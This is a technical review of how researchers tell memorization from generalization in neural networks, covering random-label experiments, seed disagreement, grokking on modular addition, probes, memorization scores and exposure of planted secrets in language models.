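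| | Confidence on unseen images | Disagreement between copies | Showings needed per image as the set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal table with even guesses | None | None | Constant |
| Shared nearest-neighbour rule | High | None | Constant |
| Networks with random labels | High | High | Falling |

The result rules out a nearest-neighbour rule shared by all the networks, but each network could still use one with its own measure of similarity. Lookup tables that each return a fixed arbitrary answer when they have no entry would also give conflicting answers with confidence.

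Earlier studies found much the same with other networks. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on the same shuffled CIFAR-10 labels. The networks' outputs matched on training images but not on test images. Their early layers were about as similar to one another as those of networks trained on true labels, but their later layers differed much more. Gu and Tresp generated realistic images that one network assigned strongly to a given class and showed them to other networks. Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically, even when their designs differed, whereas networks trained on random labels responded differently even when they shared a design. Gu and Tresp summarize this as networks having one way to learn but many ways to memorize.

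### Does the network store each label separately?

The earlier evidence against separate storage was that Attri and Guth's networks needed fewer showings of each image when the training set was larger. The fitted curve is *t* = *a* + *b*/*n*, where *t* is the number of showings per image before training accuracy reaches 95% and *n* is the number of images. For random labels, *a* was 34.7 and *b* was about 75,000. The curve therefore splits the 59 showings for 3,125 images into 34.7 + 24, and the 36 showings for 50,000 images into 34.7 + 1.5.

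Multiplying both sides of the formula by *n* gives the total number of showings, 34.7*n* + 75,000. It is as if training needed a fixed number of 75,000 showings to get started and then about 35 more for each image. In batches of 108 images, the fixed number is about 700 weight updates. This number was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, although *a* was only 10.3 for true labels.

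This interpretation weakens the case against separate storage. A network could spend the first 700 updates getting its weights into a usable state and then store each label separately, and the number of times it saw each image would still fall as the set grew. The control experiment, which kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant, doesn't rule this out. Attri and Guth used larger batches for larger sets and raised the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, by the same factor. The larger updates could have shortened the start-up phase.

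The experiment shows that how fast a network learns one arbitrary label depends on the rest of the training set. The cause is still unknown. The researchers ran each configuration once and present the formula only as a summary of their measurements at five set sizes.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found the opposite trend. Their networks needed more epochs to reach 100% training accuracy as the training set grew, especially when some of the inputs were noise. Spare capacity might explain the difference, since the narrower networks in Attri and Guth's study couldn't memorize the larger sets at all. The accuracy threshold may matter too, because the last 5% of examples can take a long time to learn.

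In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) give better evidence that a network trained on random labels does more than store a table of them. They trained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then on 25,000 different images. It learned the new images faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. A table of the old labels would not have helped, because the new images were not in it.

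Maennel and colleagues traced part of the benefit to the first layer. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, training on random labels aligns the first-layer weights with the directions in which the inputs vary most, and they observed the same effect in real images. A network can therefore learn something general about its inputs even while memorizing random labels. The researchers also rescaled the weights before the second round of training to make sure the benefit didn't come only from larger weights. With other settings, however, the earlier training slowed the network down, which they attribute to later layers that had become too specialized.

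It isn't clear how far these results apply beyond small image networks. Most come from networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with entirely random labels. Language models see many of their training sentences far fewer than 36 times, and the facts in those sentences are rarely as arbitrary as a random label. Attri and Guth leave open whether larger models, other designs, or facts in language models show the same behaviour.

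### Simple patterns before noise

When a training set mixes regular and arbitrary examples, networks tend to learn the regular ones first. Arpit and colleagues gave between 20% and 80% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. Someone who tests only the final network could therefore miss a rule that affected its outputs earlier in training. Plotting both accuracies throughout training avoids this.

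The order in which networks learn examples also depends on whether the data contain a pattern. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time or incorrectly almost every time. When the inputs were noise, the differences in accuracy between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With random labels the differences were slightly larger, which suggests that the networks still used some patterns shared by the images.

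Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tracked the order in which networks learned images throughout training. They scored each ImageNet image by how early networks learned it. Scores from two separate groups of 13 networks had a correlation of 0.99, and networks of different designs also learned the images in a similar order. But 100 networks trained on a smaller collection of animal pictures with shuffled labels memorized the pictures in different orders.

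### Comparing seeds on unseen inputs

These findings suggest another behavioural test. The experimenter trains several copies of a network on the same data with different seeds and counts how often two copies give the same answer to an unseen input. This requires no test labels.

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate between two such copies is close to their test error. On three image collections, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. If two copies disagree on 10% of new images, each is probably wrong on 10% to 13% of all the new images.

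The reason is calibration, which here means that the copies' votes match the true frequencies of the labels. Suppose that for a certain kind of image, 70% of copies answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog", and that 70% of these images really are cats and 30% are dogs. A random copy is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Two random copies agree with the same probability, so error and disagreement are both 42%. Jiang and colleagues proved that this equality holds on average whenever the copies are calibrated in this way.

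Checking whether copies of a network agree is most useful when training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is at chance, because it can distinguish memorization from a mistake in measuring test accuracy. If two memorizing copies choose independently among ten classes, they agree on about 10% of unseen images. Copies that learned a rule agree on most of them, even if wrong labels or a different class order bring their measured accuracy down to chance. For addition modulo 113, copies that had learned to add perfectly would agree on every held-out pair of numbers, even if the answers used to score them were scrambled.

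But high agreement doesn't prove that the copies learned the right rule. They would also agree if they always gave the most common answer or shared a shortcut. For example, two addition tables that ignore the order of the numbers would give the same answers to all the pairs they had stored in reverse. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, two copies of BERT gave the same answer on 93.1% of new sentence pairs from the usual source, but about 16% of their answers were wrong, more than twice the disagreement rate. All 100 copies got the same 526 examples wrong. The copies had started from the same pretrained weights, which may have made them more alike.

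Low agreement does not prove memorization either, especially when the inputs come from a different source. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds to answer questions about the locations of cities. They then trained each one on a new task, using questions in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Median accuracy was 89% on new questions of the same kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on questions that combined cities from both groups. Most of these networks had therefore learned something that worked on unseen questions, though how well it carried over to the mixed questions varied widely.

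Disagreement between the copies is also least reliable as an estimate of test error when the error is likely to be high. Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration gets worse as the copies disagree more. Checking the calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid. When training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is at chance, it is therefore safer to ask only whether the copies agree more often than expected by chance, given how often they use each answer.

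The test requires training the network again, which is usually too expensive for a large language model. It also measures what a training procedure tends to produce rather than what one particular network has learned. Yang and Park classified only 15 of their 278 networks as generalizing well to the mixed questions, and comparing a few other seeds could easily have missed them.

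## When chance test accuracy hides a general rule

Each logit is a sum of contributions from all the activations that enter the readout. A general rule can therefore contribute to the logits without raising test accuracy, as long as other contributions are larger. Anyone who sees only the network's answers will then conclude that it has only memorized its training data. Researchers have looked inside networks in three situations where this might have happened: before grokking, after training on shuffled labels, and after a sudden collapse in networks that had already grokked. The evidence for a hidden rule is good before grokking and in some of the collapsed networks, but much weaker for shuffled labels.

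### Adding by rotation

If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced equally around a circle, each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 is then at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Adding the two angles gives 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. Dropping the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113 from 150.

Nanda and colleagues discovered that their network for addition modulo 113 had learned to add in this way, even though it received the numbers as unrelated symbols. The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step is *k* times as large, so the number *a* is at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 in radians. To add *a* and *b*, the network goes through four steps:

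1. The first layer turns each number into its coordinates on the circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for *a*, and cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for *b*.
2. The middle layers multiply these coordinates and combine the products into the coordinates of the sum:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the readout compares the position of the sum with the position of *c*:
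   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
4. The readout adds up the results for all the circles, and the total is the logit for *c*.

The third step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers for each answer *c* and the readout's weights can store them. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if *c* is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

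One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer's value would be only slightly higher than those of some wrong answers. For 100 + 50, the circle with *k* = 14 gives the right answer, 37, a value of 1. It gives the wrong answers 29 and 45 a value of 0.998, because they are eight steps from 37 and eight steps on this circle make almost one full turn. The circle with *k* = 35 gives 29 and 45 a value of −0.990, so adding the values from both circles gives 37 a total of 2 and these wrong answers 0.008. Other near-ties remain, such as 21 and 53 with about 1.96, and further circles separate those from the right answer. The network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

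Finding circles in the weights doesn't prove that the network uses them to answer. Pearce and colleagues describe a small network that began to generalize and then went back to memorizing, though its first layer still had periodic patterns. Nanda and colleagues therefore relied on ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. Of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

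The readout gets the five circles from ten directions in the hidden layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. Four more networks trained from other seeds had learned the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies, and removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

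### How the rule formed while test loss stayed flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method the fully trained network used, they defined two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. Both start by using a Fourier transform to write the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*.

Restricted loss is the network's loss after the researchers set every wave to zero except a constant and those that represent *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. It falls as the rule becomes able to answer by itself. For excluded loss, they remove the key frequencies, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training pairs only. A memorized answer belongs to one pair, so its contribution should be spread thinly over all the frequencies and survive the loss of a few. Removing the key frequencies should destroy an answer that depends on the rule, so excluded loss rises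 as the network comes to rely on the rule for its training answers.

In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

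A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. For 8,000 epochs, training and test loss both stayed flat while the circuit for addition was forming and the network was changing how it produced its training answers. At epoch 9,000, the network still behaved like a lookup table, but its training answers already depended heavily on a rule that also works for unseen pairs.

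The rise in excluded loss is better evidence for this than the fall in restricted loss. Janati and colleagues show that keeping only the frequencies that fit the task can make even a lookup table score perfectly, whereas the table still gets its training answers right when those frequencies are removed.

A network can contain the general rule and still give wrong answers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that on a held-out pair the rule raises the logit of the right answer by 6, but leftover memorization raises the logit of a wrong answer by 10, so the network gets the pair wrong. On a training pair, both raise the logit of the right answer, so the network gets it right whatever their sizes. If the contribution from memorization shrinks from 10 to 4, the network gets the held-out pair right, although the rule hasn't changed.

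Weight decay, which reduces every weight by a small fraction at each update, causes this shrinkage. In the main run the fraction was 0.1%, so a weight that nothing else changed would halve in about 690 epochs. The rule needs smaller weights than the memorized answers do, so weight decay favours it once it works. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. Without weight decay or some other measure against overfitting, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

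Pearce and colleagues saw the same gradual change in a simpler task, where the rule is visible in the weights. Their network received thirty zeros and ones and had to output whether the first three contained an odd number of ones. A network that follows the rule needs only those three digits, while a memorizing network also uses the other 27 to tell its 1,200 training sequences apart. Most weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other, and test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits.

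Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number computed from a network's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. They say researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking, but grokking is also an unusually favourable setting. To compute restricted loss at epoch 5,000, Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies of the finished network. They suggest a version that doesn't need those frequencies. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest excluded loss, but it still assumes that the rule consists of waves. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts both measures to another task, whose right answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, so the researchers knew the rule in advance there too. The measures also can't predict when test accuracy will jump. In all five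 of Nanda and colleagues' runs, memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### Shuffled labels and the angle probe

In grokking, the network eventually gives the right answers, which confirms that the rule was there. Networks trained on wrong labels usually get worse at classifying new images as they fit the errors. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) asked whether the inner layers of such networks still contain the information needed to classify new images correctly.

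Before training, the researchers replaced a chosen share of the training labels with random ones. Some random labels match the originals by chance, so replacing 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset makes about 72% of all the labels wrong. The test images kept their true labels.

To examine the inner layers, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's activations to find out what information they hold. Their probe, called the minimum-angle subspace classifier, is built separately for each layer. They ran the training images through the network, recorded the layer's activations, and sorted them by label. They then added the negative of every activation vector, so that the subspaces they were about to compute would pass through zero. For each class, they found the directions in which the activations varied most, keeping enough of them to account for 99% of the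 variation. These directions span a flat region called a subspace.

To classify a new image, the probe treats the image's activations as a vector and finds the closest point in each class's subspace, called the vector's projection. It assigns the image to the class whose projection makes the smallest angle with the vector. Suppose a layer has three activations, class A's subspace is the horizontal plane, and class B's is the vertical axis. An image with activations (3, 0, 4) has the projection (3, 0, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 4) for class B. The vector has length 5, so the cosines of the angles are 3/5 and 4/5. The angles are therefore about 53 degrees for A and 37 degrees for B, so the probe assigns the image to class B.

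Ketha and Ramaswamy built one version of the probe using the partly wrong training labels the network had learned from, and another using the true labels for the same images, which the network never received. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three networks, averaged over three runs. The probe's figures are for the layer where it did best on the test images, so they slightly overstate its accuracy.

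| Images and source of the answers | 20% replaced | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: network | 87.4 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 32.1 | 9.8 |
| Digits: probe with training labels | 96.9 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 83.4 | – |
| Digits: probe with true labels | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 95 |
| Clothing: network | 77.7 | 61.4 | 43.3 | 25.6 | 10.1 |
| Clothing: probe with training labels | 83.6 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 73.9 | – |
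| Clothing: probe with true labels | 84.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 69 |
| CIFAR-100: network | 28.4 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100: probe with training labels | 38.0 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100: probe with true labels | 39.5 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 4 |

Chance accuracy is 10% for the digits and clothing and 1% for CIFAR-100. With up to 80% of the labels replaced, the probe did better than the network on all three datasets, even when it had only the labels the network had trained on. Other simple probes, such as one that picks the class with the nearest average, did about as well overall.

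The likely reason is that the true label is still the most common one in each class. When 80% of the labels in a ten-class collection are replaced at random, about 28% of the sevens are still labelled "seven", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 8% of them. A simple probe summarizes thousands of images per class and can learn the most common label, whereas the network has also fitted the individual errors.

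The column for 100% looks most like a hidden rule, but the digits network cannot have learned which images were sevens from its random training labels, which contained no information about that. The network fitted those labels perfectly and scored 9.8% on new digits, the usual signs of memorization, while the probe with true labels scored 95%. The probe learned which images were sevens from the true labels. Its score shows that images of the same digit still produce similar activations in the network, which makes them easy to sort with the true labels. A probe with only the random labels lacks that information, and Ketha and Ramaswamy exclude this case from their claim that a probe built with the training labels beats the network.

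For the question of how the network got its training answers right, the behavioural verdict was therefore correct. It had memorized them. (The clothing network is a less clear case, because it reached only 83% training accuracy on random labels.)

### Would an untrained network do as well?

Images of the same digit resemble each other before any network has processed them. A layer with random weights keeps much of that resemblance, so a probe might do well on a network that has learned nothing. To tell how much of the probe's accuracy comes from training, one has to compare it with the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network.

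Ketha and Ramaswamy ran this control. The untrained networks were at chance accuracy, but the probe on their activations often scored higher than the fully trained network, except when 20% or less of the labels were replaced. Much of the difference between probe and network in the table therefore doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

With true labels, the probe did better on the trained network than on an untrained one in at least one layer of every network they tested. With the training labels, it usually did too. One exception was the digits network with 80% of its labels replaced, where no layer of the trained network gave the probe an advantage, even though the gap between the probe's 83.4% and the network's 32.1% is among the largest in the table. The clothing network with 100% of its labels replaced was another exception. Beating the untrained network in at least one layer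 is also a lenient standard when a network has several layers.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied the probe throughout training in a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. The probe's accuracy was well above chance before the first update. In most networks trained on partly wrong labels, it then rose along with the network's own accuracy and fell less after the peak. With many labels replaced, the probe on some early layers of ResNet-18, a larger network, was more accurate before training than the network was at its best. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because those layers have so many activations (16,384 each).

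The follow-up also has better evidence that the trained network contained useful information. The angle probe's success doesn't show that a different readout would have helped, because the probe can draw curved boundaries between classes, which a readout cannot do. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore designed a linear probe, fitted it to the last hidden layer with the partly wrong training labels, and copied its weights into the readout. In many cases, this improved the network's test accuracy without further training. These networks contained information that their original readout had used badly, although their test accuracy had mostly been above chance before the change.

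### Collapse after grokking

Networks can also lose their test accuracy after they have grokked. Janati and colleagues observed such collapses in networks trained on addition modulo 113. To test whether the networks had lost the rule or still had it but no longer used it to produce their answers, they saved five networks immediately before and after a single weight update that caused a large drop in accuracy. They then combined the readout from one version with the activations from the other.

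In one run, test accuracy fell from 99.99% to 0.93%, which is about chance. The old readout scored 100% on the new activations, while the new readout scored 1.01% on the old activations, so the update to the readout caused the drop. In the other four runs, the old readout scored between 91.0% and 98.7% on the new activations, and the new readout scored between 13.6% and 66.8% on the old ones.

The activations entering the readout had acquired a very large average, the same for every question. When the readout's weights changed slightly, multiplying the change by this average added a fixed amount to each answer's logit on every question. If these additions raise the logit for 12 above all others on every question, the network always answers 12 and is right once in 113 times. Adding only these fixed amounts to the old readout's logits reproduced the 0.93%, and in the other runs it came within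 0.33 points of the accuracy after the full update.

Swapping readouts requires a good earlier readout. As a second test, Janati and colleagues fitted a new linear probe to the activations, using only the training pairs, and scored it on the held-out pairs. They did this at four stages in each of the five runs. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in per cent:

| Stage | Network, training pairs | Network, held-out pairs | New probe, held-out pairs |
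|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73–1.04 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.04–0.23 |
| Memorization | 99.95–100 | 0.08–1.02 | 0.02–1.12 |
| After grokking | 100 | 99.07–100 | 99.40–100 |
| Collapse | 0.99–48.25 | 0.93–32.12 | 98.20–100 |

At the selected collapsed checkpoints, the probe recovered 98.20% to 100% of the held-out answers. Unlike in the image experiments, it recovered almost none from an untrained network's activations, because the symbols for numbers such as 57 and 58 don't resemble each other. The probe therefore can't have learned addition from the training answers alone, and its success depends on something the network learned.

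The same probe failed during memorization, when training accuracy was nearly perfect and test accuracy was near or below chance. This supports the diagnosis of memorization, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. However, the checkpoints came from very early in that period, between updates 100 and 400, and these networks did not grok until updates 5,300 to 5,500. The result doesn't show when the useful information appeared, so a general rule could have formed slowly after those checkpoints.

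Experimenters can detect the collapse from training accuracy, even without a probe. In the run that fell to 0.93% on held-out pairs, training accuracy was 0.99%, whereas a network that had gone back to a lookup table would still get its training pairs right. Reporting both accuracies should therefore keep the collapse from being mistaken for memorization. Training for longer can also help, since test accuracy in the replayed failure described earlier was back at 99.90% within 300 updates.

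The rule is not always so easy to recover. Janati and colleagues trained four more networks with a more careful loss calculation and with layers that rescale the activations to a standard size. All four collapsed after grokking, but this time the damage came from the first layer, which turns the input symbols into activations. With the first layer from before the collapse, any combination of the other parts scored at least 97.87%. A new probe on the collapsed activations scored from 2.65% to 93.82%, so in some of these networks a new readout would not have restored the answers. The low scores don't prove that the information was gone, since another kind of probe might have found it.

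### When the verdict is wrong

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, explain delayed generalization by separating a network into its readout and everything before it. They trained networks on modular addition, on combining rearrangements of five objects, and on predicting whether the product of three particular inputs out of 40 is 1 or -1. On each task, the activations improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the readout had already adapted to the training examples. To measure this mismatch, they fitted a linear probe to the activations on the same training data and compared its accuracy on held-out examples with the network's. If the probe does much better, the readout is making poor use of the activations.

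Test accuracy only measures whether the correct answer gets the highest logit, so a network can score at chance even when it has learned a general rule. In the grokking networks, leftovers from memorization still outweighed a rule that was already forming. In the collapsed networks, a fixed shift in the logits overrode the rule. The behavioural evidence was accurate about the networks' answers in both cases, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they were lookup tables with no rule inside.

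Late generalization doesn't always mean a rule was forming all along. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits and traced the delay to an unusual training setup, which made the activations worse early in training and left the readout poorly matched to them. Probes can also mislead. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes found the right output in the activations on all eight tasks before the networks could produce it, but cautions that a probe is itself a trained classifier, so its success shows that the information is present, not that the network can use it.

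The behavioural verdict of memorization was right for the digits network with entirely random labels, and for the addition networks in the first few hundred updates. It was also right for the main run of Nanda and colleagues before epoch 1,400, when the network had memorized its training pairs and was not yet using the key frequencies. Its training and test accuracy then looked much as they would at epoch 9,000, so a researcher could not have told from the two accuracies alone which of these networks already had a rule.

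## When a small gap hides memorized examples

A network that does about equally well on training and held-out data may still have memorized thousands of individual answers. The train-test gap is an average over the whole training set, so memorized examples barely change it when they are a small fraction of that set. Test accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, since a network that scores at chance on test data may still have learned a general rule.

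### What the gap averages

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a memorization score for a single training example. Imagine training a network many times on the same *n* examples with different seeds, then many more times with example *i* left out. The score is the difference in how often the networks get that example right:

mem(*i*) = P(right on *i*, trained on all *n* examples) − P(right on *i*, trained on the other *n* − 1)

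A mislabelled photograph scores 1 if every network trained on it predicts the wrong label it was given and no network trained without it does. An ordinary picture of a cat that networks recognize whether or not they trained on it scores 0. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

The average of these scores is the train-test gap. The proof takes three steps:

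1. Average the first probability over all *n* examples. This gives the expected training accuracy of a network trained on *n* examples.
2. The second probability concerns a network that has never seen example *i*. If all the examples are independent draws from the same source, example *i* is simply a test example for that network. Averaged over random training sets, the second probability is therefore the expected test accuracy of a network trained on *n* − 1 examples.
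3. Subtract the second average from the first:

expected average of mem(*i*) = expected training accuracy at size *n* − expected test accuracy at size *n* − 1

One training example more or less hardly changes test accuracy, so in practice the right-hand side is the ordinary gap. (Feldman's lemma gives the result in error rates, but prints the two terms in the wrong order, which would make the average negative.)

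An average score can reveal little about single examples. The program for addition modulo 113 that stores its training answers and ignores the order of the numbers has a gap of 69.6 points when 30% of the table is used for training, so its average score is 0.696. But no training pair scores near 0.696. About 30% of the training pairs score 0, because the reversed pair is also in the training set and the program would get them right even if they were left out. The rest score 0.99, because without them the program would have to guess.

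Both measures can miss memorization when examples are repeated. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, leaving out one copy still leaves the other to train on, so each copy can score 0 even if the network has memorized the picture. Copies of training examples in the held-out set reduce the train-test gap.

### How a thousand examples disappear

Suppose a network has fully memorized 1,000 of its million training examples and would get each of the others right just as often if it hadn't trained on that example. Memorization then adds 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points, to the train-test gap.

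A typical test set is too small to show a difference of 0.1 percentage points. If test accuracy is 95% on 10,000 examples, its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or about 0.22 points, which is more than twice the difference. For 0.1 points to equal two standard errors, the test set would need about 190,000 examples.

Even an exact measurement of the gap doesn't show how the memorization is distributed. A gap of 0.1 points could come from 1,000 examples that score 1 or from 10,000 that score 0.1. The first case is a serious privacy problem if those 1,000 examples are patients' records.

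On harder image collections, too many examples are memorized for the gap to stay small. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, 18,099 scored above 0.25. The CIFAR-100 networks had a test accuracy of 72.3%, so if they got nearly all their training images right, the average score was about 0.28. The gap was large enough to reveal memorization, but it didn't show which images were memorized. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

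Memorization can also raise test accuracy. Feldman attributes this to the many rare kinds of example in real datasets. If only one training picture shows a certain kind of bird, a network may be unable to work out its label from the other pictures, but memorizing that label helps it classify later pictures of the same kind. A single picture doesn't show whether its kind will come up again, so a network that memorizes the useful rare examples will also memorize useless ones.

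Feldman and Zhang looked in CIFAR-100 for memorized training images that made networks much more accurate on a particular test image. Removing these images from the training set lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images that the removed images had helped with, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Some of the pairs of training and test images were near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, but most were different photographs that looked alike. A rise in test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has memorized less.

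### Wrong sums alongside the right rule

An experiment on modular addition with deliberately wrong answers clearly shows that a network can memorize and generalize at once. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97. They replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. On average, one random answer in 97 is right by chance, so about 1,630 training answers were wrong. The test answers were all correct.

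Without any measures against overfitting, the network scored close to 100% on both the training and test sets, so the gap was about zero. It had learned to add, but it had also memorized the wrong sums.

This is consistent with Feldman's identity, which applies only when the training and test answers come from the same source. If 35% of the test answers had been random too, a network that adds perfectly would have matched only 65.4% of them. The gap would then have been 34.6 points, which agrees with the scores. Each random answer would score about 0.99, because a network that had never seen it would give the true sum, and 35% of 0.99 is 0.346.

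The table shows three of the outcomes that Doshi and colleagues observed. The last column is arithmetic rather than a measurement.

| What the network learned | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points | Gap if the test answers had random errors too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule and the wrong answers | About 100% | About 100% | 0 | 35 |
| The rule only | About 65% | About 100% | −35 | 0 |
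| The training answers only | About 100% | About 1% | 99 | 99 |

The third outcome occurred when the researchers corrupted far more of the answers or gave the network far fewer pairs.

To find where the network stored the wrong answers, the researchers relied on the rule's recognizable form in the weights. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 97 weights: one for the first number, one for the second, and one for the possible answers. In a network that adds by rotation, as described earlier, these lists trace waves. There is no reason to expect waves in the weights of a neuron that stores isolated errors.

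The researchers measured this with the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics. They used a Fourier transform to split each list into components of different frequencies, calculated each component's share of the total squared strength, and added up the squares of the shares. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the strength, and 97 × (1/97)², or about 0.01, if 97 components have equal shares. A neuron's ratio is the average for its three lists.

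In the network that had learned both the rule and the errors, the ratios formed two clusters, one high and one low. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time to see what each cluster did:

- When they started with the lowest ratios, the network reproduced fewer and fewer of the wrong training answers. Accuracy on the test pairs and on the correct training answers stayed high, so overall training accuracy levelled off at around 65%.
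- When they started with the highest ratios, accuracy on the test pairs and on the correct training answers fell, while the network went on reproducing the wrong answers.

The two removals had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the network used largely separate neurons for the rule and the errors. Finding those neurons required knowing the rule in advance, as did the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking.

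Weight decay, a regularization method that counters overfitting, reduced how many of the wrong training answers the network memorized. With moderate weight decay, the network reproduced only some of them. With three times as much, test accuracy was 100% and training accuracy settled near 100(1 − ξ)%, where ξ is the share of corrupted answers. Here ξ is 0.35, so training accuracy was about 65%. The network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both sets, then lost the memorized errors, and training accuracy fell abruptly from 100% to 65%. After that it gave the true sum even for pairs whose training answer was wrong, though someone watching only the training accuracy would have thought it was getting worse.

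Weight decay and dropout left the network with fewer memorizing neurons and more wave-like ones. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence on the answer. In one-layer transformers and deeper networks, however, only weight decay led to the second outcome in the table. With still higher weight decay, the original network generalized and then lost both the rule and the memorized answers.

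### Memorization before test loss rises

Experiments show that language models can start memorizing long before held-out loss stops falling. A common rule is to stop training when that loss stops falling, on the assumption that memorization starts then.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence with a made-up social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network to predict the text character by character. They stopped training at the lowest validation loss. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network filled in the rest of the number. The network had about 600,000 weights, far too few to store the whole text.

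To track memorization over time, the researchers planted a random nine-digit number and ranked all one billion possible numbers by the probability the network gave them. They defined exposure as log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of the planted number's rank. Exposure here ranges from 0 to about 30, and each additional point halves the number of guesses needed to find the planted number.

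In a run on a tenth of the text, exposure was already 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. In another run, on a twentieth of the text, test loss was lowest and exposure highest at epoch 10. Exposure was slightly lower at epoch 40, when the network had long been overfitting, and the planted number ranked first at every epoch after the tenth. Stopping training at the lowest test loss would have left the number almost fully memorized.

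The average loss could not have revealed this either. Knowing the number saves at most 30 bits, or 0.000006 bits per character over about five million characters. Accuracy also failed to reveal memorization in a test with a larger, word-level language model, where two training set-ups led to nearly the same accuracy but very different exposure. The researchers could extract a random phrase from one of the networks if the phrase appeared nine times in the training text.

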